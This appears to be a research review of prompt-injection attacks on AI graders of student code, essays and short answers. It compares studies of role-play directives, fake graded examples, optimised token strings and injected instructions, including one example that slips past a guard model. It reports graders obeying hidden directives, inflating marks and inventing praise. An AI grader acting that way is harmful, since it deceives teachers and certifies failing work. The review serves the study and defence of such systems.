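GPT-5 Mini's 29.5% with the role-play directive was only four points above that model's average across all strategies, which include emojis, flattery and fake hypnosis, so it may not reflect occasional obedience to the directive. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference was eight points.

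The severity index suggests that many of these rises were noise. GPT-5 Mini's index for role play is too low for its success rate, and the same is true over all strategies. The rises alone should give an overall index of at least 3.8, but the published figures imply about 0.1. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rises should give at least 3.7, but the published figures imply about 0.4. Many other grades must therefore have fallen with both models. There is no obvious reason why a directive to give full marks would lower so many grades. Adding any text to a program may change these graders' marks in either direction.

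To check whether GPT-5 Mini and GPT-OSS-120B obeyed the directives, researchers could add a harmless comment of the same length to the same programs. If a quarter of the grades still rose by more than 15 marks, the two models obeyed very few of the directives.

Noise can't explain the role-play results at the top of the table, where more than 90% of grades rose. It also can't explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's average severity index of 25.7 over all strategies, which means rises clearly outweighed falls.

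### How many programs went from fail to pass?

With DeepSeek-V3.2, 95.8% of grades rose by more than 15 marks, but far fewer programs may have gone from fail to pass. The severity index puts some limits on how many programs did so.

A grade that doesn't cross the pass mark can rise by at most 50, so its severity is at most 50, while a grade that crosses can have a severity of up to 100. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an index of 61.1 on C++ programs, so at least 22% of them must have crossed. Its index over all four languages was 51.0, which shows only that at least 2% of the programs crossed.

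If every program that crossed the pass mark received full marks and no grade fell, each crossing would have a severity of 100 and every other success a severity above 15. With an index of 51.0, at most 43% of the programs could then have crossed. The true share could be higher if some programs only just passed or if some grades fell.

The index has a maximum of 100, and it can reach 50 even if no program went from fail to pass. Sahoo and colleagues nonetheless describe indices of around 50 as close to the theoretical maximum and conclude that the attacks consistently turned fails into perfect scores.

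### Is C++ a special weakness?

Sahoo and colleagues report that GPT-5 has a "C++ Blind Spot". Role play succeeded on 91.0% of the C++ submissions it graded and 62.1% of the Python submissions. They attribute the gap to C++'s wordiness and long block comments, which give directives more room and overwhelm the model, while Python's cleaner layout makes directives easier to notice.

The 29-point gap between the two languages is probably real, since it would be very unlikely to arise by chance even with only 100 programs in each. The explanation for the gap is much weaker, given the full set of role-play rates.

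| Model | C | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 97.8% | 91.7% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.5% | 100.0% | 90.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 82.6% | 97.8% | 89.1% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.6% | 94.6% | 85.0% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 96.7% | 78.0% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.5% | 80.7% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 | 73.2% | 91.0% | 60.1% | 62.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.5% | 33.3% | 32.1% | 25.6% |
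| GPT-5 Mini | 27.5% | 33.3% | 34.4% | 23.0% |
| Mean | 72.6% | 80.6% | 71.3% | 72.8% |

Java has GPT-5's lowest rate and the lowest mean, but it should be nearly as weak as C++ if comments and boilerplate were the cause. C and Java allow the same kind of block comments as C++, and Java is also known for wordy code. C++ has the highest rate for only four of the nine models, and Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.2-3B did worst on Python, the language that is supposed to expose directives.

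Still, the mean for C++ is about eight points higher than for any other language, possibly because the C++ programs came from different assignments. One of the four source collections consists of Python and Bash submissions from particular courses, so the languages don't share a common set of problems. If the C++ programs were worse or harder to judge, their clean grades would have been lower, with more room to rise. The severity index was highest on C++ for six of the nine models, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

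Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared languages more fairly in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions in each language to problems of similar difficulty from beginner programming contests, then added a short comment declaring the code correct. The comment is false evidence rather than a directive, and the models are older, but the experiment tests whether comments influence grades more in C++.

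The comment made GPT-4o worse at recognising incorrect programs by 9.4 percentage points in C++, 12.1 in Python and 12.3 in Java. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the drops were 8.1, 11.7 and 13.2 points, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet they were 15.8, 15.4 and 19.3. With difficulty held roughly equal, the drops in C++ were about as large as those in the other languages, and often smaller.

### Conditions that the studies did not test

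The graders in both studies judged code without running it, and neither team tested a defence. In the December paper, Sahoo and colleagues recommend several, including removing comments and fixing the grader's role so that a submission can't change it, but they did not measure whether these work. They call their results a worst-case baseline, which is fair in that the graders had no protection. But the attacks could have been stronger, because the researchers did not revise the directives after seeing how a model responded.

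The January paper's claim about full marks for code that does not compile seems to conflict with its rule that every attacked program must compile. Sahoo and colleagues also write, among the limitations, that a strict compilation check might reject some of their attacks, specifically in C++. Some attacked programs may therefore have broken the rule, and the C++ results may include more of them than the results for other languages.

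One of the strategies could break it easily. It puts emojis in the names of variables and functions, which Python does not allow.

### Tests on newer models

The BITS Pilani results apply to models from 2024 and 2025. None of the later work described below tests a role-play directive on a grader built with a model from the second half of 2026.

The November 2026 study by Hajizada and colleagues comes closest to testing actual grading, though it also used models from 2025. They wrote one weak answer to each of three questions from a machine-learning assignment and added six kinds of attack to each answer. The attacks included an order to override the instructions, a false message that grading was complete and a self-assessment that echoed the rubric. Their grader had several defences, such as markers around the student's text that a submission could not imitate.

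None of the attacks raised GPT-4.1's average marks. With GPT-4.1 Mini, all six raised the mark on one question, by an average of 1 point out of 10, and none raised it on the other two. This may be a small effect of the attacks, but all six marks were compared with the mark for the same unmodified answer. If the grader marked that answer one point too low, every attack would appear to add a point. On one of the other two questions, the attacks lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's marks by an average of 0.83 out of 8, and the researchers suggest that some of them drew attention to the answer's weaknesses.

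GPT-4.1 Mini did far better here than in December 2025, when a generous-teacher role play raised the grades it gave by 55.8 marks out of 100. The defences may have helped, but none of the six attacks used that role play, so the two results don't conflict.

Newer models have been tested on a related task, finding security flaws. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested eight models on 100 short programs, each with one known flaw. Some versions had comments claiming that a security team had already approved the code, and some of these comments included an instruction not to report the flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws without comments and 94% with them. GPT-5.2 went from 93% to 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 92%. None of the eight models' detection rates changed by a statistically significant amount.

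This resistance may depend more on the task than on the models' age. Two older open models in the same test, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, resisted the comments just as well, although they found only 70% to 72% of the flaws to begin with. A security reviewer has to name a particular flaw visible in the code, while a grader has to choose a number, often with no single right answer. Thornton also left out blatant orders to ignore previous instructions because a human reviewer would notice them, but a student could use such orders if no human reads the work.

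Thornton used comments fixed in advance, whereas *ALIBI* (2026) examines attackers who adapt false comments to the code under review. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) changed only the information around the code. They found that the supposed author's reputation, the wording of the task or an earlier verdict could shift the security judgments of all eight models they tested.

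*Threat report* (2026), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, also found differences among seven unnamed models that judged 100 malicious scripts. With twenty reassuring comments added, the three most advanced models detected as many scripts as before or slightly more, but one cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%.

Newer models are also good at spotting broken code when nobody is trying to mislead them. Farrag cites a 2026 test by Mahmud in which twelve then-current models reviewed circuit designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. They more often erred by rejecting correct designs, at rates between 2% and 59%. The test included no embedded directives, so it doesn't show whether the models would have given the same verdicts if the designs had contained instructions to approve them.

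## Are essays and short answers graded any more safely?

Hidden instructions can also raise the marks that AI graders give to essays and short answers. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the average gain ranged from zero to most of the grading scale, depending on the model, the instruction and where it appeared in the prompt. A false pass is also harder to prove with essays and short answers than with code.

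### One directive for thirty questions

The broadest of these tests is the June 2026 study by Li and colleagues at Michigan State University. They collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in four subjects. Most of the questions come from college courses on artificial intelligence, with four each from school chemistry and earth science. The essays, by students in grades 7 to 10, seem to answer a single question, so the essay results may depend on that question's topic.

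The attacker in this study is a student who sees only final marks and doesn't know the model, the rubric or the rest of the prompt. Students rarely know exam questions in advance, so each attack had to use text that would work for any question. The researchers tried three kinds:

- handwritten directives, the five described earlier, such as a claim that the teacher has revised the rubric
- refined directives, which a second language model writes and then tries to improve after seeing how far they raised the marks on practice answers
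- fake graded examples, a run of 32 invented gradings placed before the student's real answer, in which every answer gets full marks and praise, whatever its quality

These are the success rates, which count any rise, averaged over the four subjects:

| Grader | Handwritten directives | Refined directives | Fake graded examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 62% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 49% | 60% |
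| GPT-5 Mini | 77% | 28% | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 44% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 2% | 47% |
| Mean | 66% | 37% | 68% |

The average over all graders, attacks and subjects was 56.9%. The refined directives did worse than the handwritten ones with all five graders. Li and colleagues suggest this was because the attacking model received only a mark, with no explanation of why an attempt had failed.

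Both kinds of directive almost always failed on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded at most 9% of the time in every subject, and in three cases the directive lowered marks by about a quarter of a mark on average. The fake examples worked far more often, on 72% of essays, 53% of answers about artificial intelligence, 44% in earth science and 20% in chemistry. Marks rose by an average of 15% to 24% of the scale in the first three subjects. The average rise in chemistry was 3%, which could be chance.

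Some successes were very small. With the fake examples, GPT-5 Mini raised the marks of 92% of essays, but the mean rise across all essays was only 13% of the three-mark scale. If each of those 92% had gained at least one whole mark, the mean rise would have been at least 23%, even if the rest had fallen from full marks to zero. Each mark is an average of five gradings, so a success can apparently be a fraction of a mark.

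The mean rise is therefore a better guide to what a student gains. On average, the handwritten directives raised marks by 29% of the scale, the fake examples by 25% and the refined directives by 9%, although Li and colleagues call the fake examples their strongest attack.

### Why fake examples can work where orders fail

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, without further training. If the prompt shows several answers, each followed by a mark, the model tends to mark the next answer in the same way. People who build honest graders rely on this. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) graded student essays with a prompt that contained two example essays, their suggested scores and the reasons for them, and instructed the model to calibrate its standards on these examples.

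Fake grading examples have the same form as honest ones. In one printed by Li and colleagues, a blank answer receives full marks and praise for technical details it doesn't contain. A grader that imitates this example learns to give full marks and invent reasons for them.

An order to give full marks openly conflicts with the rubric, and developers now train models to handle such conflicts. The fake examples contain no order to refuse. They look like evidence of how this teacher applies the rubric, and most rubrics need some interpretation. They also differ from the attacks that detectors usually look for. One guard model caught 96% of the handwritten directives but only 3% of the fake examples.

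*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) divides attacks on AI judges into those that inject a command and those that shift the verdict through content. Fake examples don't fit neatly into either group, because they contain no command and no claim about the student's own answer.

This explanation fits Claude Sonnet 4.6's results, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the examples are also much longer than a one-sentence directive and come before the answer instead of after it. Adding 32 honest gradings of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the false marks. The handwritten directives succeeded more often than the examples with GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B.

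### One sentence in a national exam essay

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (January 2026), Karjus and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on essays from a trial run of Estonia's school-leaving exam. The rubric has nine criteria worth up to 3 points each, for a total of 27. The model graded one criterion at a time, so it processed each essay nine times.

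The researchers randomly selected 100 essays by ninth-grade students and added one sentence to the end of each, in which they claimed to override the grading instructions and demanded the maximum score. This produced the gains of 2 to 16 points mentioned earlier, with an average of 6.43.

Karjus and colleagues describe most of the gains as small, but a good essay has few points left to gain. Without the added sentence, GPT-4.1's grades for all the ninth-grade essays averaged about 17.8 out of 27. If the 100 essays tested with the sentence were typical, it recovered about 70% of the 9.2 points they had lost on average.

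The prompt had no protection against directives, and the essay came after the instructions, so the added sentence was close to the end of the prompt. Karjus and colleagues present this as a small, unsystematic check, and it covers one sentence and one model from April 2025. It still shows that splitting a rubric into separate requests does not by itself protect a grader, because every request includes the essay with the directive in it.

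### Do failing answers pass?

Some of the rises that Li and colleagues measured are so large that many answers must have gone from fail to pass, although neither study counted false certifications. With Llama-3.1-8B, the handwritten directives raised earth science marks by an average of 83% of the scale. If the pass mark is half the scale, at least 65% of the answers must have gone from fail to pass, by the same reasoning as for Gemini 2.5 Flash's code grades. With Gemini 3 Flash, the average rise was 76% of the scale, so at least 52% of the answers must have done so.

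Milani, Franzoni and colleagues (2025) measured passes more directly in *When AI Is Fooled*, using 32 real exam answers from Hong Kong Baptist University. The question asked for an analysis of a wellness company's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. It was worth 12 marks, with 4 needed to pass and 9 for a top grade.

They uploaded the answers to six chatbots in the versions available in August 2025: ChatGPT (with GPT-4o), Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3, Perplexity and Copilot. They tested two hidden directives, one to give at least a pass and one to give a top grade. When the chatbots graded one answer at a time, both directives produced the intended grade every time with all six. Marks rose by an average of 1.4 to 2.3 with the pass directive and 3.8 to 5.6 with the top-grade directive.

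So every failing answer the researchers tested passed. There can't have been many, since the 32 answers were spread over four grade bands, and an answer counted as failing if the chatbot itself had failed it without the hidden instruction. The researchers had also revised the instruction's wording after early trials in which some chatbots followed it only weakly or mentioned it in their comments. The 100% pass rate therefore applies to instructions fitted to these chatbots, which newer versions have since replaced.

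The directives worked less well when the chatbots graded all the answers in one session. The request for a top grade then succeeded on 9% to 63% of answers, depending on the chatbot, and the average rise was 0.4 to 2.0 marks. Milani and colleagues write that grading in batches amplifies the distortion, but these figures suggest that it reduces it.

When grading in batches, the chatbots were more generous even without a directive, and four of the six failed nobody. The researchers therefore couldn't test whether a directive would make those four pass answers they would otherwise fail.

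The written comments sometimes revealed the attack. DeepSeek raised one failing answer to 9 out of 12 but described the analysis as "critically underdeveloped". Copilot gave the same answer the same mark, but the directive also changed its comment from calling the analysis incomplete and poorly structured to saying that the answer addressed the key points. A teacher who checks that marks and comments agree might catch the attack on DeepSeek but not the one on Copilot.

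### Readable orders and machine-made strings

A directive doesn't have to be readable. In *GradingAttack* (2026), Li and colleagues at Jinan University compared a role-play directive, which only asks the grader to pretend that the answer is correct, with strings of 20 tokens found by automatic search. The search changes the string one token at a time, for up to 500 rounds, and keeps the changes that make the desired grade more likely. It needs access to the model's internal calculations, which students normally don't have.

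The team tested seven open models on one set of science answers written by students and four sets of mathematics problems answered by 42 language models.

Averaged across models, role play obtained the wanted grade on 38% to 49% of answers, depending on the dataset, and the machine-made strings did so on 15% to 28%. Results varied widely between models. Role play worked on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at least 98% of the time on every dataset, while the strings worked at most 14% of the time. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the two attacks were about equally successful on two of the mathematics datasets. Role play had its lowest success rates, 0.3% to 8%, on Qwen2.5-7B, the one model without instruction tuning.

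These rates may be too high for a real classroom, because the main results seem to put the directive where students often can't. On the college-entrance mathematics problems, role play succeeded 49.3% of the time when the directive came at the end of the whole grading prompt, 29.5% when it came directly after the student's answer, and 14.8% when it came directly before the answer. The 49.3% exactly matches Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's figure in the main results, so the team probably placed the directive at the end there too. Students control only their answers, so they can reach the end of the prompt only if the teacher's template puts the answer last, as the Estonian one did.

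The results for Llama-3.1-8B also show that a single success rate is a poor measure of how easily a model can be steered. Role play obtained the wanted grade on only 5% of science answers in *GradingAttack*, but handwritten directives raised every mark the model gave in the Michigan study. The two teams used different directives, prompts and scales, and counted success differently.

### Are smaller models easier to fool?

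An early comparison of model sizes suggested that essays and short answers might be graded more safely. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (April 2025), Maloyan and Namiot tested five models as judges: Gemma 3 27B and 4B, Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus. (B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.) The tasks were two sets of human preference judgments, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and a set of code reviews. An attack counted as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison.

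Averaged over four kinds of attack, the success rate was 66% for the small Gemma, 62% for the large one, and 53% for Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the five models. The rates for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were lower, at 37% and 34%, but these two differ from the open models in much more than size.

The gap between the two Gemma models is small enough to be chance, and it reverses when measured by how often the attacks changed the verdict (about 45% of the time with the large Gemma and 30% with the small one). Maloyan and Namiot's own results don't support their conclusion that smaller models are more vulnerable, at least as a general rule.

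Their headline rates also appear to combine attacks written into the submitted work with attacks that tamper with the judge's own instructions, which a student normally cannot change. Text in the submitted work alone succeeded 36% to 53% of the time, depending on the kind of attack, while tampering with the instructions succeeded 47% to 69% of the time.

Later results don't show a simple effect of size either. In *GradingAttack*, the larger of two tuned Qwen2.5 models followed role play more often than the smaller one on all five datasets, but it resisted the machine-made strings better. In the Michigan study, the small Qwen3-4B resisted handwritten directives better than GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash did.

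*Adaptive Adversaries* (July 2026) tested somewhat newer models on a related task. In one scenario, an attacking model tried to get a research paper accepted, with 60 attempts against each defending model. It never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, but it succeeded once against GPT-5.4 and 47 times against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one attempt, Gemini accepted a forged change to a reviewer's score that the attacker had put into the paper authors' reply.

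The ranking changed in a scenario about keeping a secret, where Claude Opus 4.6 gave in to manipulation 38 times out of 60, GPT-5.4 14 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12 times. A model that resists manipulation in one task can be the most easily manipulated in another, so a school would need to test its AI grader on grading. None of the tests in this section covers a model released in the second half of 2026.

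### Grading without a compiler

The success rates can't show whether code or prose is graded more safely, because the code studies left out small score increases, while the Michigan study counted increases of any size.

The mean rises are easier to compare, and they differ widely between code and essays. The severity index published for the January code study implies that role play raised GPT-5 Mini's code grades by an average of at most 0.6 marks out of 100, but handwritten directives raised its essay marks by an average of 43% of the scale. Differences in directives, rubrics and reply formats could explain a gap that large, but counting rules can't. The essay grader reasoned in writing before it gave a mark, while the code grader returned only five numbers.

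Maloyan and Namiot used the same rule to count successful attacks on code reviews and preference judgments, and their attacks succeeded on about 42% of the former and 60% of the latter. But preference judgments are not essay marks, so a changed verdict can't be equated with a two-point rise in a mark.

Code and essays differ more clearly in what researchers can check. In the code studies, researchers could add a directive and be sure that it hadn't improved the program. No part of an essay is certain to be irrelevant, so deleting a suspicious sentence may remove part of the argument rather than an attack.

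Essays also often try to persuade, so an instruction to the reader is not suspicious in itself. A demand for full marks still stands out because it is about the grade rather than the topic. A claim to have met the rubric's criteria is harder to distinguish from normal essay writing, since an ordinary conclusion may say that the essay has considered both sides.

An essay's style can mislead a grader even when the essay contains no instructions to the grader. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) describes an automatic method of changing a text's style that raises the scores AI judges give it on a range of benchmarks. With essays, part of such a gain may be deserved, because the Estonian rubric rewards a captivating title and a rich vocabulary.

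Human marks are a less certain check than a program's tests. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, two examiners mark each essay without seeing the other's score, and a third marks it if the two scores differ by more than 30%. Scores differed by that much for 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. Of the 96 students who appealed in 2024, 60% received a higher score. If a hidden instruction moves an essay just over the pass mark, some examiners might have passed it without the instruction.

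Many short answers are easier to check, because a mathematics problem usually has one correct result and a science question may have a reference answer that lists the required points. Giving full marks to a blank or plainly wrong answer is then as clearly a false pass as passing a function that returns nothing.

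## Does training for helpfulness cause the failure?

Helpfulness training probably makes graders easier to steer. In the closest comparison available, a model with this training followed a role-play directive on most answers, while the version without it almost never did. But the evidence doesn't support Sahoo and colleagues' stronger claim that models that follow instructions better are worse at judging.

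### The case for blaming obedience

In its strongest form, the argument is that developers reward a model for doing what a request asks, and ordinary helpfulness training gives it little practice at reading a request without acting on it. An instruction hidden in a student's work has the form of a request. More such training would therefore make the model better at following a teacher's rubric, but also more likely to follow a student's hidden instruction. A teacher who picks the model that follows detailed rubrics most faithfully would then be picking the one that is easiest for students to cheat.

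Sahoo and colleagues support this by pointing to the direction of the errors. They argue that if a directive merely confused the grader, grades would scatter both up and down. In the worst cases, grades instead move towards the high score specified in the directive, so the researchers call the failure "capitulation" rather than confusion. That is a fair reading of the role-play results for a model such as DeepSeek-V3.2, which raised nearly every grade. Those results show that the model followed the directive, but not which part of its training made it do so.

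### What nine finished models can show

The January 2026 study compared nine finished models but did not test any of them both with and without RLHF. Sahoo and colleagues also did not measure how well any model followed instructions, so they based their claim that this skill correlates with weaker judgement on the models' reputations for helpfulness and reasoning.

The paper lists size, a possible stand-in for skill, for six of the nine models. The rank correlation between size and the role-play success rate is 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the larger model is always more vulnerable. Pairs from the same developer fit the claim better. Role play succeeded more often with GPT-5 than with GPT-5 Mini, and more often with Llama-3.1-8B than with Llama-3.2-3B. But these are only two pairs, and the models in each differ in more than size.

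According to an appendix to the paper, proprietary models often did better than large open ones, which suggests that RLHF may weaken judgement. But the developers of proprietary models use RLHF too, so its presence alone can't explain the difference.

GPT-5 Mini and GPT-OSS-120B had by far the lowest role-play rates. In the main text, Sahoo and colleagues say that GPT-5 Mini falls back on the rubric because it is less capable of following complex instructions. In an appendix, they instead suggest "Safety-First" training as the reason. For GPT-OSS-120B, they suggest lighter instruction tuning. They tested none of these explanations.

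They also use low ability to explain the opposite result. In one appendix, they say small models such as Llama-3.1-8B are vulnerable because of their limited capacity, although the main text presents the same model as a leading example of too much obedience. Low ability can't predict a model's role-play rate if it explains both the lowest and the highest rate in the study.

Low ability is a poor explanation for GPT-5 Mini's behavior. In the Michigan State study of June 2026, handwritten instructions raised most of the marks it gave, so the model can understand and follow instructions in a student's text.

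Training on an instruction hierarchy is a rival explanation. A model with this training should rank the system prompt, which tells it to act as a strict evaluator, above a comment in a student's program. OpenAI developed both resistant models, and *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work by OpenAI researchers on teaching models such a ranking. This training could explain the two low rates without low ability or light tuning. It can't be the full explanation, because GPT-5 comes from the same company and usually followed the role play. Sahoo and colleagues did not consider hierarchy training, and comparing finished models cannot isolate its effect.

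### One model with and without the training

*GradingAttack*, the 2026 study of graders that mark answers as correct or incorrect, contains a better comparison. Li and colleagues at Jinan University tested Qwen2.5-7B, a base model trained only to predict text, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model after further training to follow instructions. The table gives the share of answers for which each attack obtained the grade the attacker wanted.

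| Answers graded | Role play, base | Role play, Instruct | Machine-made strings, base | Machine-made strings, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College-entrance mathematics | 0.3% | 61.7% | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 2.2% | 81.0% | 3.2% | 8.4% |
| Primary-school mathematics, English | 0.5% | 57.6% | 2.9% | 15.1% |
| Primary-school mathematics, Chinese | 8.1% | 52.9% | 6.7% | 22.7% |
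| School science | 3.2% | 76.4% | 4.8% | 9.2% |
| Mean | 2.9% | 65.9% | 3.8% | 13.2% |

Role play worked over 20 times as often on the tuned model as on the base model. Among results on grading, this is the most direct evidence that training for helpfulness causes the failure. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that the tuned Qwen2.5 models are more inclined to comply with role play. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of RLHF, because the Instruct version includes all the training that Alibaba, its developer, did after the first stage.

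The base model may also be a bad grader. If it responded by writing another exam question, or marked nearly everything incorrect, it would rarely give the grade the attacker wanted and would look robust. The paper doesn't report how accurately the base model graded before the attacks.

The paper's results with machine-made strings give a partial answer. The strings are not readable orders, so they can affect a model even if it isn't obedient. They also rarely worked on the base model, which could mean that it seldom gave a usable grade at all. But they rarely worked on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct either, with an average success rate of 6.4%, although role play almost always steered that model. A low success rate with the strings therefore doesn't prove that a model can't grade.

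The second hint comes from the camouflage score, which combines an attack's success rate with the change in the grader's accuracy. Working backwards through the formula, we find that the base model's accuracy under role play stayed at 98% or more of its earlier level on all five datasets. (The formula is symmetric, so accuracy could instead have fallen to about 1% or 2% of that level, but this is unlikely given how little the attack changed.) The base model must therefore have marked some answers correctly before the attack, and the directive hardly affected it. How many it marked correctly is unknown.

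Comparing the tuned and untuned versions gives good evidence that tuning makes a model steerable, but it isn't evidence that tuning makes a model a worse grader, since a teacher might not be able to use the untuned version at all.

### Models that learn a single task

Some researchers have tried to make a model useful without teaching it to follow instructions. Their method, JATMO (short for "Jack of All Trades, Master of One"), trains a base model on one narrow task, using examples that contain no instructions. The model never learns to follow instructions in general, so it should treat an injected instruction as more text to process.

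Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested this by putting beauty-product reviews into groups of three, having GPT-3.5 summarise each group, and training three small base models on 1,500 of these examples. For comparison, they gave the same training to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already had general instruction tuning. They then attacked each model with 144 prompts from an automatic search, which had combined and varied prompts to find ones that worked. Half of the prompts asked the model to add a particular word to its summary, and half asked for the current date.

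The summary score below measures overlap with the reference summaries, from 0 to 1.

| Model | General instruction tuning | Summary score | Attacks obeyed, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | No | 0.29 | 14 (10%) |
| LLaMA 2-7B | No | 0.33 | 16 (11%) |
| Qwen1.5-4B | No | 0.43 | 36 (25%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 0.88 | 144 (100%) |

GPT-3.5 had the same narrow training as the others and still obeyed every attack, so training on one task doesn't remove obedience a model has already learned. This suggests that the obedience comes from general instruction tuning. But GPT-3.5 is also a different and probably much larger model. A fair test would also have trained LLaMA 2-7B-Chat, the instruction-tuned version of one of the three base models, on the same reviews.

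Suri and McCrae also observe that the models that wrote better summaries obeyed more attacks, and they describe this as a link between helpfulness and vulnerability. The two rankings in the table do match, but the table covers only four models, and GPT-3.5's summary score is inflated because it wrote the reference summaries. A model that can barely summarise three reviews may also be too weak to carry out an injected instruction.

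The base models sometimes failed by obeying commands such as "append" or "rewrite", although they had never had instruction tuning. Suri and McCrae attribute this to the models' original training data, which included many online tutorials and how-to guides. In these guides, text that carries out an instruction often comes after it. A model can therefore learn to obey some instructions just by predicting text.

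### Do more capable models obey more often?

The idea that better models might be easier to hijack is older than AI grading. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest whose results appeared in 2023, collected tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. One task asked a model to repeat or capitalise text that contained an instruction to do something else. *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection* (Sun and Miceli-Barone, 2024) recounts that larger models followed the injected instruction more often. Later work found that performance on most of the contest's tasks eventually recovered in much larger models.

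Sun and Miceli-Barone then tested translation. They asked a model to translate a question, but began the text to be translated with an instruction to answer the question instead. They counted an output as a translation if it ended in a question mark. This measure is rough because a model that repeated the question would also pass, but it separates translations from answers fairly well.

They compared three families of models without instruction tuning (T5, GPT-3 and Llama 2) with their tuned counterparts (FLAN-T5, InstructGPT and Llama 2-chat). If tuning caused larger models to obey more, the effect should have appeared only in the tuned families. It didn't:

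- The largest GPT-3 model did much worse than the middle-sized ones when translating from English into German and French, although it had no instruction tuning. InstructGPT showed the same pattern.
- Untuned Llama 2 also got worse with size when the prompt contained no example translation. With a single example, the trend mostly disappeared or reversed.
- In the tuned Llama 2-chat family, performance first fell with size and then recovered.
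- Two later tuned models from OpenAI, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did better than earlier models of the same size.

Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that instruction tuning or training on code may reduce the problem by helping a model work out the task from the prompt as a whole. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, but the result still counts against any theory that instruction tuning is necessary for the failure.

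In the same tests, models given the injected instruction translated 63% of German questions into English but only 49% of English questions into German. Even without the instruction, they answered English questions more often than German ones. The paper attributes this to mostly English training data, which makes English text a stronger distraction. The tuning was the same in both directions, so a model can be easier to divert simply because it understands the diverting text better.

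In *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) directly compared how well models follow instructions with how well they resist injected ones. They asked eight models to answer a question from a search result that had a second question added at the end. A system prompt told the models to ignore any instructions in the search result. For each model, they measured how often it answered the user's question correctly and how often it answered the injected one. They also listed published scores from AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following.

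| Model | AlpacaEval score | Resistance to the injected question |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 92.7% | Among the three weakest |
| Claude 2 | 91.4% | Among the three strongest |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | 90.6% | Weakest |
| Vicuna-33B | 89.0% | Among the three strongest |
| Vicuna-13B | 82.1% | In between |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 81.1% | In between |
| Alpaca-7B | 26.5% | Among the three weakest |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not listed | Among the three strongest |

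The four models with the highest scores include two of the most robust and two of the least robust. Alpaca-7B was poor at both following instructions and resisting injected ones. The weaker models were especially sensitive to where the injected question appeared and did worst when it came last. The researchers suggest that these models respond to the end of the prompt without understanding all of it, which is a different fault from excessive helpfulness.

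The same study also has some evidence for the opposite view. When the researchers added a phrase to the injected question telling the model to disregard earlier instructions, the three most robust models lost the most accuracy, while the three least robust hardly changed. A model has to understand such a phrase before it can obey it. But the difference may be partly because the least robust models had already lost much of their accuracy and had less left to lose.

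An appendix to *Meta-SecAlign* gives stronger support for the claim. In it, Chen and colleagues compared tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, in ascending order of ability, without any special defence. Llama-3.3-70B, the most capable, had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark in the comparison. Size can't explain why it did worse than Llama-3.1-70B, since both have 70 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues call this a proxy study because they had to assume that Meta trained the three models in similar ways.

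Their results for two Qwen models suggest the same thing. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email on a user's behalf, injected instructions succeeded 3.4% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 26.7% against Qwen3.6-27B, a model from April 2026. But the smaller model completed only 43% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 90% for the larger one. An attack succeeds only if the model carries out the attacker's task, so some of the smaller model's apparent resistance is probably due to its inability to do those tasks.

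The newest benchmark, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), found mixed results. It tested 19 models as agents, working through long tasks by running commands on a computer. The researchers hid malicious instructions in files, command output and other material that the agents came across. Without defenses, about 20% of attacks succeeded across all models. The results for three OpenAI models illustrate how little a model's size or age reveals about its vulnerability to these attacks.

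| Model | Attack succeeded, according to an AI judge | Attack succeeded, according to automatic checks | User's task completed without an attack | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
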